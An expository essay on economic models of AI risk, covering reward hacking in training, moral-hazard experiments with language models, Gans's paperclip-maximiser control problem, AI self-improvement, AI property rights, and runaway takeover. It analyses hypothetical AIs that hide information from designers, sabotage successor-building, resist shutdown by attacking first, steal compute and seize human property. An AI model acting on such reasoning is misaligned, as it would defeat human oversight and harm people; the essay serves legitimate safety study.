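Both conditions hold in the following example. A factory robot maximises output, and its owner also cares about clean air. The levels of output and air quality can add up to at most 10. A shortage of either causes harm of 1 at level zero, and the harm halves with each unit gained and doubles with each unit lost:

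| Output | Air quality | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | −5 | 32 |
| 20 | −10 | 1,024 |

If air quality cannot fall below −5, the harm stops at 32. If it can fall to −10, the harm reaches 1,024, and if there is no floor, the harm has no limit.

The result applies to an agent that optimises without stopping and can convert what people value into what its objective rewards. A thermostat's objective omits almost everything people care about, but the thermostat does no harm because it can only turn the heating on and off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating every incomplete objective as unsafe, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. An ASI could take far more actions than a thermostat, so the same omission would be more dangerous.

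Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every feature omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain it makes is a real gain. But few tasks can be done without changing anything else, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. On the website, they would add diversity and well-being once these had fallen to 5. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from revising its objective. A misaligned ASI might not meet the last two conditions.

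### Training shapes what the agent wants

An employer takes an agent's wants as given and changes which actions will satisfy them. Someone who likes money and dislikes effort still does after signing a contract. Developers training an AI system instead score its behaviour and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Unlike a wage, the score gives the system nothing it can spend, and the system need not have wanted it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a seemingly critical difference" between AI alignment and ordinary contracts. In principle, the designer chooses the agent's goal, so the two have no conflict for an incentive to resolve.

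If training worked perfectly, the agency problem would disappear. The agent in the bonus example would have no better use for its computing power than the company's project, so it would lose nothing by working carefully. The bonus and the rent would both fall to zero. The agent could safely control a stock worth a million, because it would want to use the stock only as the company wished. No contract between people can achieve this, so economic models that assume conflicting wants may overstate the risk from AI.

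Training can also create a conflict that nobody intended. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass 60 per cent of the time, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of cheats. The other 70 per cent of cheats pass, so training makes cheating more common, although the developers wanted the opposite. Training would favour honest attempts only if reviewers caught more than 40 per cent of cheats. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected test answers into their programs or play down problems to score well. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a system that cares about its score.

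Developers cannot easily tell what goals an AI has acquired in training. A system whose goal is to finish the task might behave the same during training as one whose goal is a high score or influence. This uncertainty also makes punishments harder to design. A fine deters an employee because nearly everyone wants money, but the threat of losing computing power deters an AI only if computing power is one of its goals or a means to one.

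Developers can use training to change what an AI agent wants, which an employer cannot do to an employee. This gives the agent a reason to resist that an employee doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a sufficiently strategic AI might expect its designers to change its objective, and might hide information from them to prevent it. Retraining therefore helps most before the agent can plan this way.

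Most organisations that use AI did not train it. A company that rents a finished model can give it instructions and check its work, but mostly has to accept the preferences that training produced, so it is more like an employer than the developer is. Phelps and Ranson, quoted in a comment under Hanson's post, made this argument in 2023 and tested it on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a simple online shopping task, both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more according to the information each side had, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values it had from training.

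### Language models as economic agents

Rauba and colleagues defend the use of economic models partly by arguing that developers train language models to optimise an objective, which makes them more like textbook agents than people are. But training only selects behaviour that scored well, so it takes experiments to find out whether a trained model weighs costs and benefits as a textbook agent would.

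*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out what such an agent would do. The agent secretly chooses which language model to use for a task and how much text the model may generate while reasoning. Extra reasoning helps less and less, so the agent switches to a more expensive model only when the reward is high enough, and the principal sets a payment that rises with results. In simulations based on two sets of test questions, both sides converged on roughly the strategies the theory predicts. But the simulated players were learning algorithms designed to seek a payoff, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how language models behave.

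Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested language models directly. In this game, an agent can answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or give up those points and pay a fee to look up a hidden danger in its partner's task. In the most tightly controlled version, a script plays the partner, and the pair succeeds only if the agent looks up the danger. Success is worth 1 point in total, and the agent receives a fixed share of it. Looking up the danger therefore pays for the agent only if

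share ≥ 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, the agent loses 0.05 by helping, although the two together gain 0.55. The agent has the same reason to neglect its partner as the company's agent has to work carelessly.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like a textbook agent. The share at which it began to help differed from the prediction by only 0.013 on average. It never helped when it would lose 0.05 by doing so, helped 68.9 per cent of the time when it would break even, and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which helping meant losing points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in giving their reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the partner's safety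 first.

Fable 5 was much less generous when copies of itself replaced the scripted partner and the players had to pass on warnings themselves. With a fee of 0.15, it looked up the danger only 5.6 per cent of the time, while Sol did so 98.9 per cent of the time. A model's response to incentives in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its response in another. The points were only numbers in a prompt, and no model could steal anything, so the game is closer to the bonus example than to the stolen-stock example.

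Malenfant then used an automatic method to rewrite a model's instructions so that the group would score more. The team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of turns on which it looked up the danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the standard game, where the dangerous option always looked the most valuable. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the dangerous option was the one that looked least valuable. The score rewarded safe choices and penalised checking, so instructions that used the pattern to avoid the danger without checking scored higher.

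## Could an AI control the AIs it builds? Gans's model

An AI that delegates work to other AIs faces the same agency problems as its human owners, and some of its agents may become stronger than it is. The economist Joshua Gans used this to argue that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might choose not to seek power, because it would have to build another AI to gain that power.

### An economy without trade

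Gans needed a model in which the strong don't have to trade. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has. Taking things uses up no resources, and the weak cannot join forces. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything a weaker person holds.

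Suppose Ann is stronger than Bill, who is stronger than Cath, and there are three houses. Ann takes the house she likes best, Bill takes the one he prefers of the other two, and Cath gets the last one. A market would produce the same result if Ann had the most gold and Cath the least. The outcome is also efficient in the economist's sense, because nobody could get a better house without someone else getting a worse one. Economists often praise markets for their efficiency, and Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise about the message this sends to students. If an AI that wanted only paperclips took everything from humanity, that outcome would be efficient too, because giving anything back would reduce the number of paperclips it could have.

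Cath gets a house only because Ann and Bill have no use for a second one. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that people can consume only so much. Without that limit, they say, the strongest agent would get everything and the model would be uninteresting. Gans starts from the case in which the strongest agent does get everything.

### A paperclip maximiser in the jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) first proves that an AI will take everything if it is stronger than every human and always gains from having more resources. This is nearly true by definition, but each condition could fail. An AI that can make paperclips only from metal has no use for forests, though it might learn to make them from wood. Even an AI with a limited goal might always want more resources. Bostrom argued that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep spending resources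 on checking its count. The strength condition is easier to meet in the model than in reality, because the model only requires the AI to be stronger than each person separately, while real people form armies.

In Gans's second proposition, the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it, for example on weapons or on learning to persuade people. Suppose ten people hold 10 units of resources each, and each step up in strength lets the AI rob one more person, starting with the weakest. The first step is free, the second costs 1 unit, the third costs 2, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. Every step brings in more than it costs, so the AI robs all ten people. It takes 100 units, spends 45 and keeps 55 for paperclips. If the cost rose by 3 units with each step instead, the fifth step would cost 12 and bring in only 10, so the AI would stop after four steps with 22 units and leave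 the six strongest people alone.

The AI can also use only the resources it has already taken to complete each step. If the third step in the first example required 30 units, the AI would have only 19 when it reached that step and could not continue, even though completing the remaining steps would have left it with 27. Security measures that make the early steps require more resources could therefore stop an AI that would be much harder to stop later.

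Humans produce nothing in this model, so the AI has none of the reasons for restraint that Thompson's taxing ASI has.

### Why the AI might refuse power

Gans's third proposition reverses the result by changing how the AI gains strength. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on a separate AI with a specialised goal, and that gaining power requires an AI whose specialised goal is power.

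Suppose the paperclip AI has earned 5 units by trading. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, the new AI will become the strongest agent, take the humans' 100 units and the paperclip AI's 5, and spend them all on getting more power. A rule that made the new AI hand over whatever it didn't need would not help, because an AI that wants unlimited power always needs more. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it doesn't switch on the power-seeking AI and keeps its 5 units.

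Gans calls this a control problem, Bostrom's term for the problem humans face when they build a superintelligence. It arises when a new AI is stronger than its builder, has different interests, and wants more than the builder and everyone weaker hold. Under this definition, the builder can be a human or an AI.

The paperclip AI would still switch on research specialists, such as one that works out how to turn wood into metal. These specialists have no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them if necessary. The specialists would not create a power-seeking AI either, because it would rob them too. All the AIs therefore stay weak and get what they need by trading.

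Gans concludes that humans "cannot be made worse off" by such an AI. This goes too far because an AI that only trades could still push wages below subsistence. The argument also doesn't rule out harm from a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power. Gans (2018) considers this the greater risk in *AI and the paperclip problem*.

### Does seeking power require a power-seeking AI?

Gans defends the need for specialists by citing the division of labour, which the mathematician Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. A specialist learns a task faster and does it better. But a specialist in a task need not have that task as its ultimate goal. A security guard may be very good at guarding a factory without wanting to guard as many factories as possible. So the paperclip AI could try to build an AI that was skilled at seizing resources but wanted them only for paperclips.

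Gans doubts that this would work, because the new AI could never be certain that it had enough power or that its maker would not need it again. It would therefore keep running and using resources that could have become paperclips. But his result holds only if the paperclip AI ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose the new AI takes the humans' resources, wastes 20 of the 55 units left after its costs, and hands over the other 35. The paperclip AI then has 40 units instead of 5.

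The paperclip AI does not need to be sure of its successor's loyalty either. Gans accepts that his result could fail if AIs solved the control problem "with perfect confidence", but much less confidence might be enough. Suppose a loyal successor would bring the paperclip AI's total to 60 units, and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. If *p* is the chance of loyalty, an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips will take the gamble if

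60*p* > 5,

which means any chance above one in twelve. Most people would want far better odds before risking everything they had. The AI might also wait for better odds, but only if waiting cost it little.

The distinction between research and power is also blurred. In Gans's examples, turning wood into metal is research, and pulling down buildings for their metal is a way to gain power. A robot designed to dismantle derelict buildings for a fee could do either job. He also counts new ways of trading as a source of strength, so an AI that merely got better at selling paperclips could become more powerful without switching on a power-seeking AI.

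### Could an AI improve itself and keep its goals?

Gans's other objection to his own argument is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent. If it could ensure that its later self kept its original goals, the second proposition would apply again, and the AI would take everything whenever it gained by doing so. Gans says he cannot settle in his paper whether this is possible.

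The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks an AI would find it hard to control the AIs it builds. His paper *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) reaches a conclusion like Gans's without assuming that improvement needs a separate specialist. Salib imagines an AI that developers reward for making paperclips, but which learns to value bending metal, because bending metal earned the reward. It then retrains itself using the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them, and comes to value casting. Its developers would call it an improvement because it makes more paperclips, but it is a failure by the original AI's values because it casts metal that the original wanted to bend.

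Something similar happened in an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

An AI could copy the reward that its developers wrote, but it would have more trouble copying the goals it had learned, because these are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. It also could not rely on correcting a mistake afterwards because, as Salib points out, a version with new goals would want to keep them.

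Salib thinks whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning its successors. If it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, it will do so for a while. If it can align its successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to hold back. He expects recognising the danger to be easiest and alignment hardest, so an AI of roughly human ability would see the risk, be unable to remove it, and prefer to wait.

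Many humans are in the same position and build more capable AI anyway. Salib suggests that arms races may be why, and cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate more easily than people to avoid one. His forecast therefore depends on AIs being good at cooperating with each other, an ability that is itself somewhat worrying.

### Delegating to copies

An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by delegating to exact copies of itself. The copies would start with the same goals because they would not need retraining. A thousand copies could divide the work, with some making paperclips and others seizing the resources needed to make them.

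Salib replies that copies with the same goal can still be rivals. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy competes with it for the metal. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever made them, would not care which copy got the metal.

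He also notes that corporations and governments often act against the goals of the people in them, and a large group of copies might do the same. Claude Fable 5 often neglected its own copies in Malenfant's experiments. Copies are therefore not perfectly reliable, but an AI willing to gamble on a successor with a one-in-ten chance of loyalty would probably accept some neglect among its copies.

An AI could also do more without retraining by running on faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively safe for the AI, though he thinks running much faster could eventually change its goals. He adds that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people might notice. An AI that could rent or steal time on existing chips would be harder to spot.

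### How developers use AI now

Current practice looks more like delegating to copies than like Gans's model. Developers often run many instances of one model together, with one instance assigning tasks to the others. They can make an instance write or review code by changing its instructions, without training a separate model whose only goal is that task. This counts against the assumption that specialised work requires a specialised goal, although it doesn't prove that a group of instances would keep following a plan to seize power.

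Companies also use models to help build their successors, for instance by writing code and producing training data. A model that feared its successor could refuse, do bad work on purpose or try to pass its own goals on to the new model, but the company could assign the job to another model or to people. A reluctant AI can slow progress only if its developers depend on it and cannot easily tell that it is holding back.

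An AI also has less reason to refuse to build a successor if it expects its developers to replace it anyway. If the paperclip AI sees an 80 per cent chance that they will soon switch it off and take back its 5 units, refusing is worth only 1 unit on average. Building a successor would then be worthwhile at any chance of loyalty above one in sixty, provided a loyal successor could prevent the shutdown and still deliver 60 units.

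### Why Thompson leaves this argument out

Thompson calls Gans a rare exception among economists for considering the incentives of a misaligned AI. He sets Gans's argument aside to study a harder case, an ASI strong enough to control any AI that works for it. His explanation of why such an ASI might tax people instead of robbing them therefore does not depend on whether Gans is right.

However, the assumption makes humans easier to replace. An ASI that can control its agents can hand mines and factories over to them without risking a revolt. An ASI that can't control them would gain less from displacing human workers, and might prefer to keep them because they threaten it less.

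### A delay that depends on alignment staying hard

Gans's result fails if an AI can use copies, accept some risk or specialise without changing its goals. Salib's argument withstands some of these objections. If people find it hard to control an AI more capable than themselves, an AI about as capable as people may too, and a cautious one might delay improving itself. That delay could give people time to discover its goals while they can still correct it.

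The delay would end once the AI could align its successors. It would align them with its own goals, so its success would not make humans any safer. Human research could also end the delay. Better methods for reading and setting an AI's goals would help developers build systems they could trust, but a misaligned AI that learned these methods could use them to align its successors.

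## Property rights for humans and for AIs

If an ASI were stronger than every government, no court could make it return stolen land, but property law could still protect people if AIs had their own reasons to preserve it. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009, and more detailed versions have followed.

### Law-abiding neighbours

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable machines to people who retire to a foreign country. Retirees live on their savings, so they don't need the locals to want their skills. They need their neighbours to keep the law more than they need them to share their values.

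Suppose a couple with $500,000 retire to a country whose religion and politics they dislike. They can live comfortably on $20,000 a year if the locals respect their savings and their home. They would soon be poor in a country where everyone shares their opinions but robs foreigners. By the same reasoning, people could live alongside a paperclip maximiser if it respected their property and bought its zinc from them instead of taking it.

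Foreign retirees are in a better position than humans would be, though, because they usually bring money they earned elsewhere, and the host country gains when they spend it. Human savings in an AI economy would mostly be claims on that economy, such as shares in factories that AIs run. If AIs paid dividends on those shares and humans spent them on goods, the AIs would give up the goods and only get their own money back. They would be better off cancelling the shares, unless doing so had other drawbacks for them.

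### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026) say in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that that cost could be the loss of trade with humans. Peter Salib is the legal scholar who doubts that AIs will want to improve themselves, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They focus mainly on misaligned AIs that are powerful enough to do great harm but not to be sure of defeating humanity.

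Under today's law, such an AI would be its developer's property. The developer could retrain or delete it, and the police would take the developer's side if the AI resisted. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the developer has good reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first. A limited attack would be risky for either side, because the other could survive and retaliate.

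Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which AIs and humans each choose to attack or ignore the other. Shutting AIs down or retraining them counts as an attack by humans. The AIs' payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AIs face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

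The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, perhaps because the fighting would wreck too many power stations, neither side would want to break an existing peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

Threatening AIs with penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. In one version, humans spare the AIs but still make them work for human goals, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. Both sides prefer this to their alternatives, since the AIs would get 1,000 by rebelling and humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. Satisfying both sides therefore takes more than 4,000 in total,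 so no division would work if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs would also doubt that the right would last, since humans could gain by withdrawing it.

### Paying for peace with small trades

A contract between humans and AIs not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. But courts could enforce smaller bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own what they earn, and to sue people who damage them.

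In the model, each side gains 3 from a contract that both honour. This is tiny compared with 5,000, but they can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. The choice then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans honour contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs honour contracts | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

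The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it could also make peace impossible. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, all future trade is worth 300, and no number of trades is enough. The patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.8 is enough. With one a week, it has to be about 0.97.

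The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it has been trading. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits. The article's appendix describes a three-round game with smaller payoffs. Trading in every round earns 12, while attacking in the last round leaves the attacker with a total of 10. If the attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would finish with 18, so it would attack. Peace therefore depends on the trade that both sides still expect. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game must have no fixed last round, and that their argument fails if human labour stops being worth buying.

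Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side is still better off attacking if it expects the other to attack. If peace is worth 6,000 to an AI, the AI will trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If peace is worth 5,100, that chance must be below one in eleven. Since suspicion alone could start a war, Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. People would give something up by doing so, so AIs could take it as evidence that people meant to keep trading.

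The article also cites evidence that trade reduces conflict between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in either study could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

### Why AIs might protect people who do no work

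Guive Assadi (2026) also argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs should own property, but his argument would hold even if human labour were worthless. He thinks AIs would protect human property in order to protect their own. Owners work and invest only if they expect others to leave their property alone. If some AIs robbed humans, every AI would have to consider whether its own property might be taken next.

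Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. He also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause of the collapse.

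Suppose AIs own 900 units of wealth and humans own 100. If seizing the human share made AIs trust each other less, and this reduced the value of their own holdings by 12 per cent, they would gain 100 units and lose 108. If humans owned only 10 units out of 1,000, a loss of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the theft. Humans would therefore be a less tempting target if they were relatively poor, provided that robbing them still made AIs trust each other less.

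Assadi adds that property rights for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If AIs owned their wages, a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that wanted to repay it. This incentive may be narrower than he hopes, since an AI could want to repay its developer but care about nobody else. An AI secretly seeking influence would also pay for as long as it needed the developer's trust.

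### Could AIs agree on rules that leave humans out?

AIs that needed property rules might not need those rules to cover humans. Assadi considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, for beings that coordinate better than humans can, or for AIs alone.

A single dominant AI would have no other AIs to alarm. Assadi thinks such an AI could emerge only through a sudden jump in ability. He gives only a 5–10 per cent chance to an explosion in which AI software rapidly improves itself, because he thinks the supply of chips and data could not keep up. He also doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, and argues that better coordination alone does not lead to robbery, since Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach and the man's property is still safe.

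As for rights that cover only AIs, he observes that most obvious ways to divide the world do not lead to war. Mixed groups of humans and AIs might just as easily oppose each other. Denying AIs rights could itself set them against humans, since slave revolts have led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

The ice cream seller is weak evidence because he is protected by courts and police that are stronger than Amazon. A rule that protects only AIs' property is also a more serious threat than Assadi allows. AIs can easily tell humans from AIs, so an AI that saw others rob humans might conclude that only humans were at risk. Similarly, when Henry III ruined England's Jewish lenders with taxes, the Italian lenders stayed in business.

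AIs might still worry, because they become outdated too. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have good reason to object to a rule that anyone who can no longer do useful work loses their property. Whether robbing humans would frighten AIs therefore depends on whether the AIs thought the humans were robbed for being human or for being obsolete.

### Losing property without theft

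AIs that influenced legislation could take human property without breaking any rules. Suppose a woman lives on land that a data centre would rent for $100,000 a year, and her other income is $30,000. A tax of half the rental value would cost her $50,000 a year, so she would have to move out and rent out the land. She would keep $50,000 of the rent, or only $5,000 if the tax rate were 95 per cent. AIs that owned land would pay the same rate, but they could use their influence to get the money back as subsidies for data centres. The tax would not disrupt production as the Bolsheviks did, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of land.

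Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AIs until their rights meant nothing. They reply that few governments do this to foreign companies or immigrants, even though these groups often cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of having them there. This incentive would not protect people who contributed nothing except land. They would be safer if humans kept control of legislation and AIs had only private rights, but only while AIs obeyed the legislature.

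AIs could also persuade people to sign bad contracts. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, because children would otherwise agree to foolish ones. Salib and Goldstein mention this rule when discussing AIs that are too easily fooled to benefit from rights. In a deal with an ASI, the human would be in the child's position. The law could let people cancel such deals, but AIs would then have less reason to trade with them.

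### Owners who could not defend themselves

Weak owners have often lost their property to stronger neighbours. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and many took up the modern farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land in the 1830s and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi replies that the removal was a mistake that harmed the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. He blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

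He may be right about the causes, but the cost did not prevent the removal. White Americans also kept buying and selling land among themselves. They could see that the government was treating the Cherokee as an exception.

Assadi accepts that complete dispossession has probably benefited those who carried it out at least once, in nineteenth-century Tasmania. The colonists had far better technology, and the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the colonists could negotiate. In India, by contrast, British rule left some royal houses with their lands until 1948. He infers that humans would be in most danger if a separate and much stronger society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined human organisations. But gradual contact is not enough on its own, since the Cherokee had dealt with the United States for decades before losing their lands.

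### Getting richer and losing control

Human owners might lose power even if nobody took their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's aristocrats owned much of the land and dominated politics. They were well placed to pay for factories and railways, but over the next two centuries most of their power passed to people with newer kinds of wealth. Many of their descendants are still rich, though others lost their estates in revolutions and land reforms.

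Human investors might lose ground to AIs in a similar way. They could try to buy a share of everything, but could not buy shares in businesses that AIs owned privately. They would also depend on AI managers who understood the new industries much better than they did. Hanson accepts that AIs that saved their agency rents could come to own most capital. The AIs would not need to earn a higher return than humans to do so. If AI managers keep 10 per cent of the profits on human wealth and everyone reinvests what they have, the human share of the economy falls by 5 per cent each time the economy doubles. After 14 doublings, humans who began with everything own just under half, though they are far richer than before. People could avoid this loss if their AI managers were loyal, but misaligned managers would not be.

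In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect a similar shift once AI can do every essential task. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. If AIs keep their own earnings and respect human property, a human economy and an AI economy grow side by side, but the human economy's share of the total shrinks towards zero.

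The two economies might then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could disregard human ownership, seize all the physical capital and set human incomes "potentially at zero". Policies such as giving everyone a share of capital could spread human wealth more evenly but could not stop an AI from taking it, so Growiec and colleagues compare these policies on the assumption that no takeover occurs.

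Hanson's comparison is a partial reply, since retirees can live well without owning most of the country. But they need savings. Growiec and colleagues report that ownership of public stocks in the United States has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Most people would need to receive some capital before they could retire comfortably under the protection of property law.

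### Rights for AIs with the wrong goals

An AI that could earn money could also spend it on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. Giving it rights before anyone had fixed its goals might therefore help it cause the disaster that the rights were meant to prevent.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war worse if the AI used it to become unbeatable. Suppose war is certain without rights, and humans lose half the time. With rights, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI becomes unbeatable and then attacks, and otherwise there is peace. Rights then cut the chance of defeat from 50 to 20 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights were only 30 per cent, the chance of defeat would be 15 per cent, and granting rights would raise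 it to 20 per cent. The reply therefore depends heavily on the assumption that war is almost certain without rights. Developers who could correct a misaligned AI before it could fight would have less reason to accept that assumption.

To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would be forbidden to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules, unlike one that expected to be deleted. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. As in Thompson's first game, the rules would work only while humans could detect violations and collect the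 fines.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference for AIs that can already overpower humanity and gain nothing from trade: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily capable for this to apply, because it would need to win while losing almost nothing. Some systems that people call superintelligent might not be that capable.

### What breaking the rules would cost an AI

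A war that destroys resources gives even the stronger side a reason to make a deal. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, AIs and humans are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But an ASI that was certain to win, in a war that destroyed only 2 per cent of resources, could expect 98 per cent, so it would have no reason to accept a deal that left humans with more than 2 per cent.

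Humans could try to make war more damaging for AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. An ASI would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, so the system would have to be very hard to find or switch off.

Damage from fighting is only part of what an AI would lose by taking human property. Suppose it would gain 100 from the property but lose 30 in the fighting, 40 in future trade with humans and 50 because other AIs trusted it less. The losses total 120, so it obeys the law. If robots then learn to do the work humans were selling, the loss falls to 80 and the AI takes the property, although neither its goals nor the law have changed. Hanson's retirees have no labour to sell and could not win a fight, so they would depend almost entirely on the AIs' need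 to trust each other.

AIs' need for secure property rights protects humans only if AIs cannot rob humans without making their own property less secure. It might help if people and AIs held shares in the same companies under the same rules. A register that recorded which owners were human would make it easier to rob only the humans, as the English crown's register of loans made Jewish lenders easier to tax.

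## One dominant AI or many rivals

People could flee from one ASI to another, or rely on AIs' need to trust each other to respect property, only if there were several AIs of roughly equal strength. Whether there would be depends on how far the most capable AI could get ahead of the rest. Even several equal AIs would not protect people if they all worked together.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a runaway leader

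In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left every competitor behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for this rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that builds tools, uses them to build better tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Sets of tools sometimes improve each other quickly, but he counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

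The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals early forms of email, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

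He takes the same lesson from economic growth. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he writes that most innovation has been small, incremental and spread over many places and industries. Humans did displace pre-human species, but he attributes this to those species being bad at sharing innovations. Since then, sharing has let most of the world gain from even the biggest inventions.

Sharing limits how far a leader can get ahead. Suppose a leading company finds 10 improvements a month and its rival finds 6. If nothing leaks, the gap grows by 4 a month indefinitely. If the rival learns of each of the leader's improvements four months late, the gap never exceeds 40.

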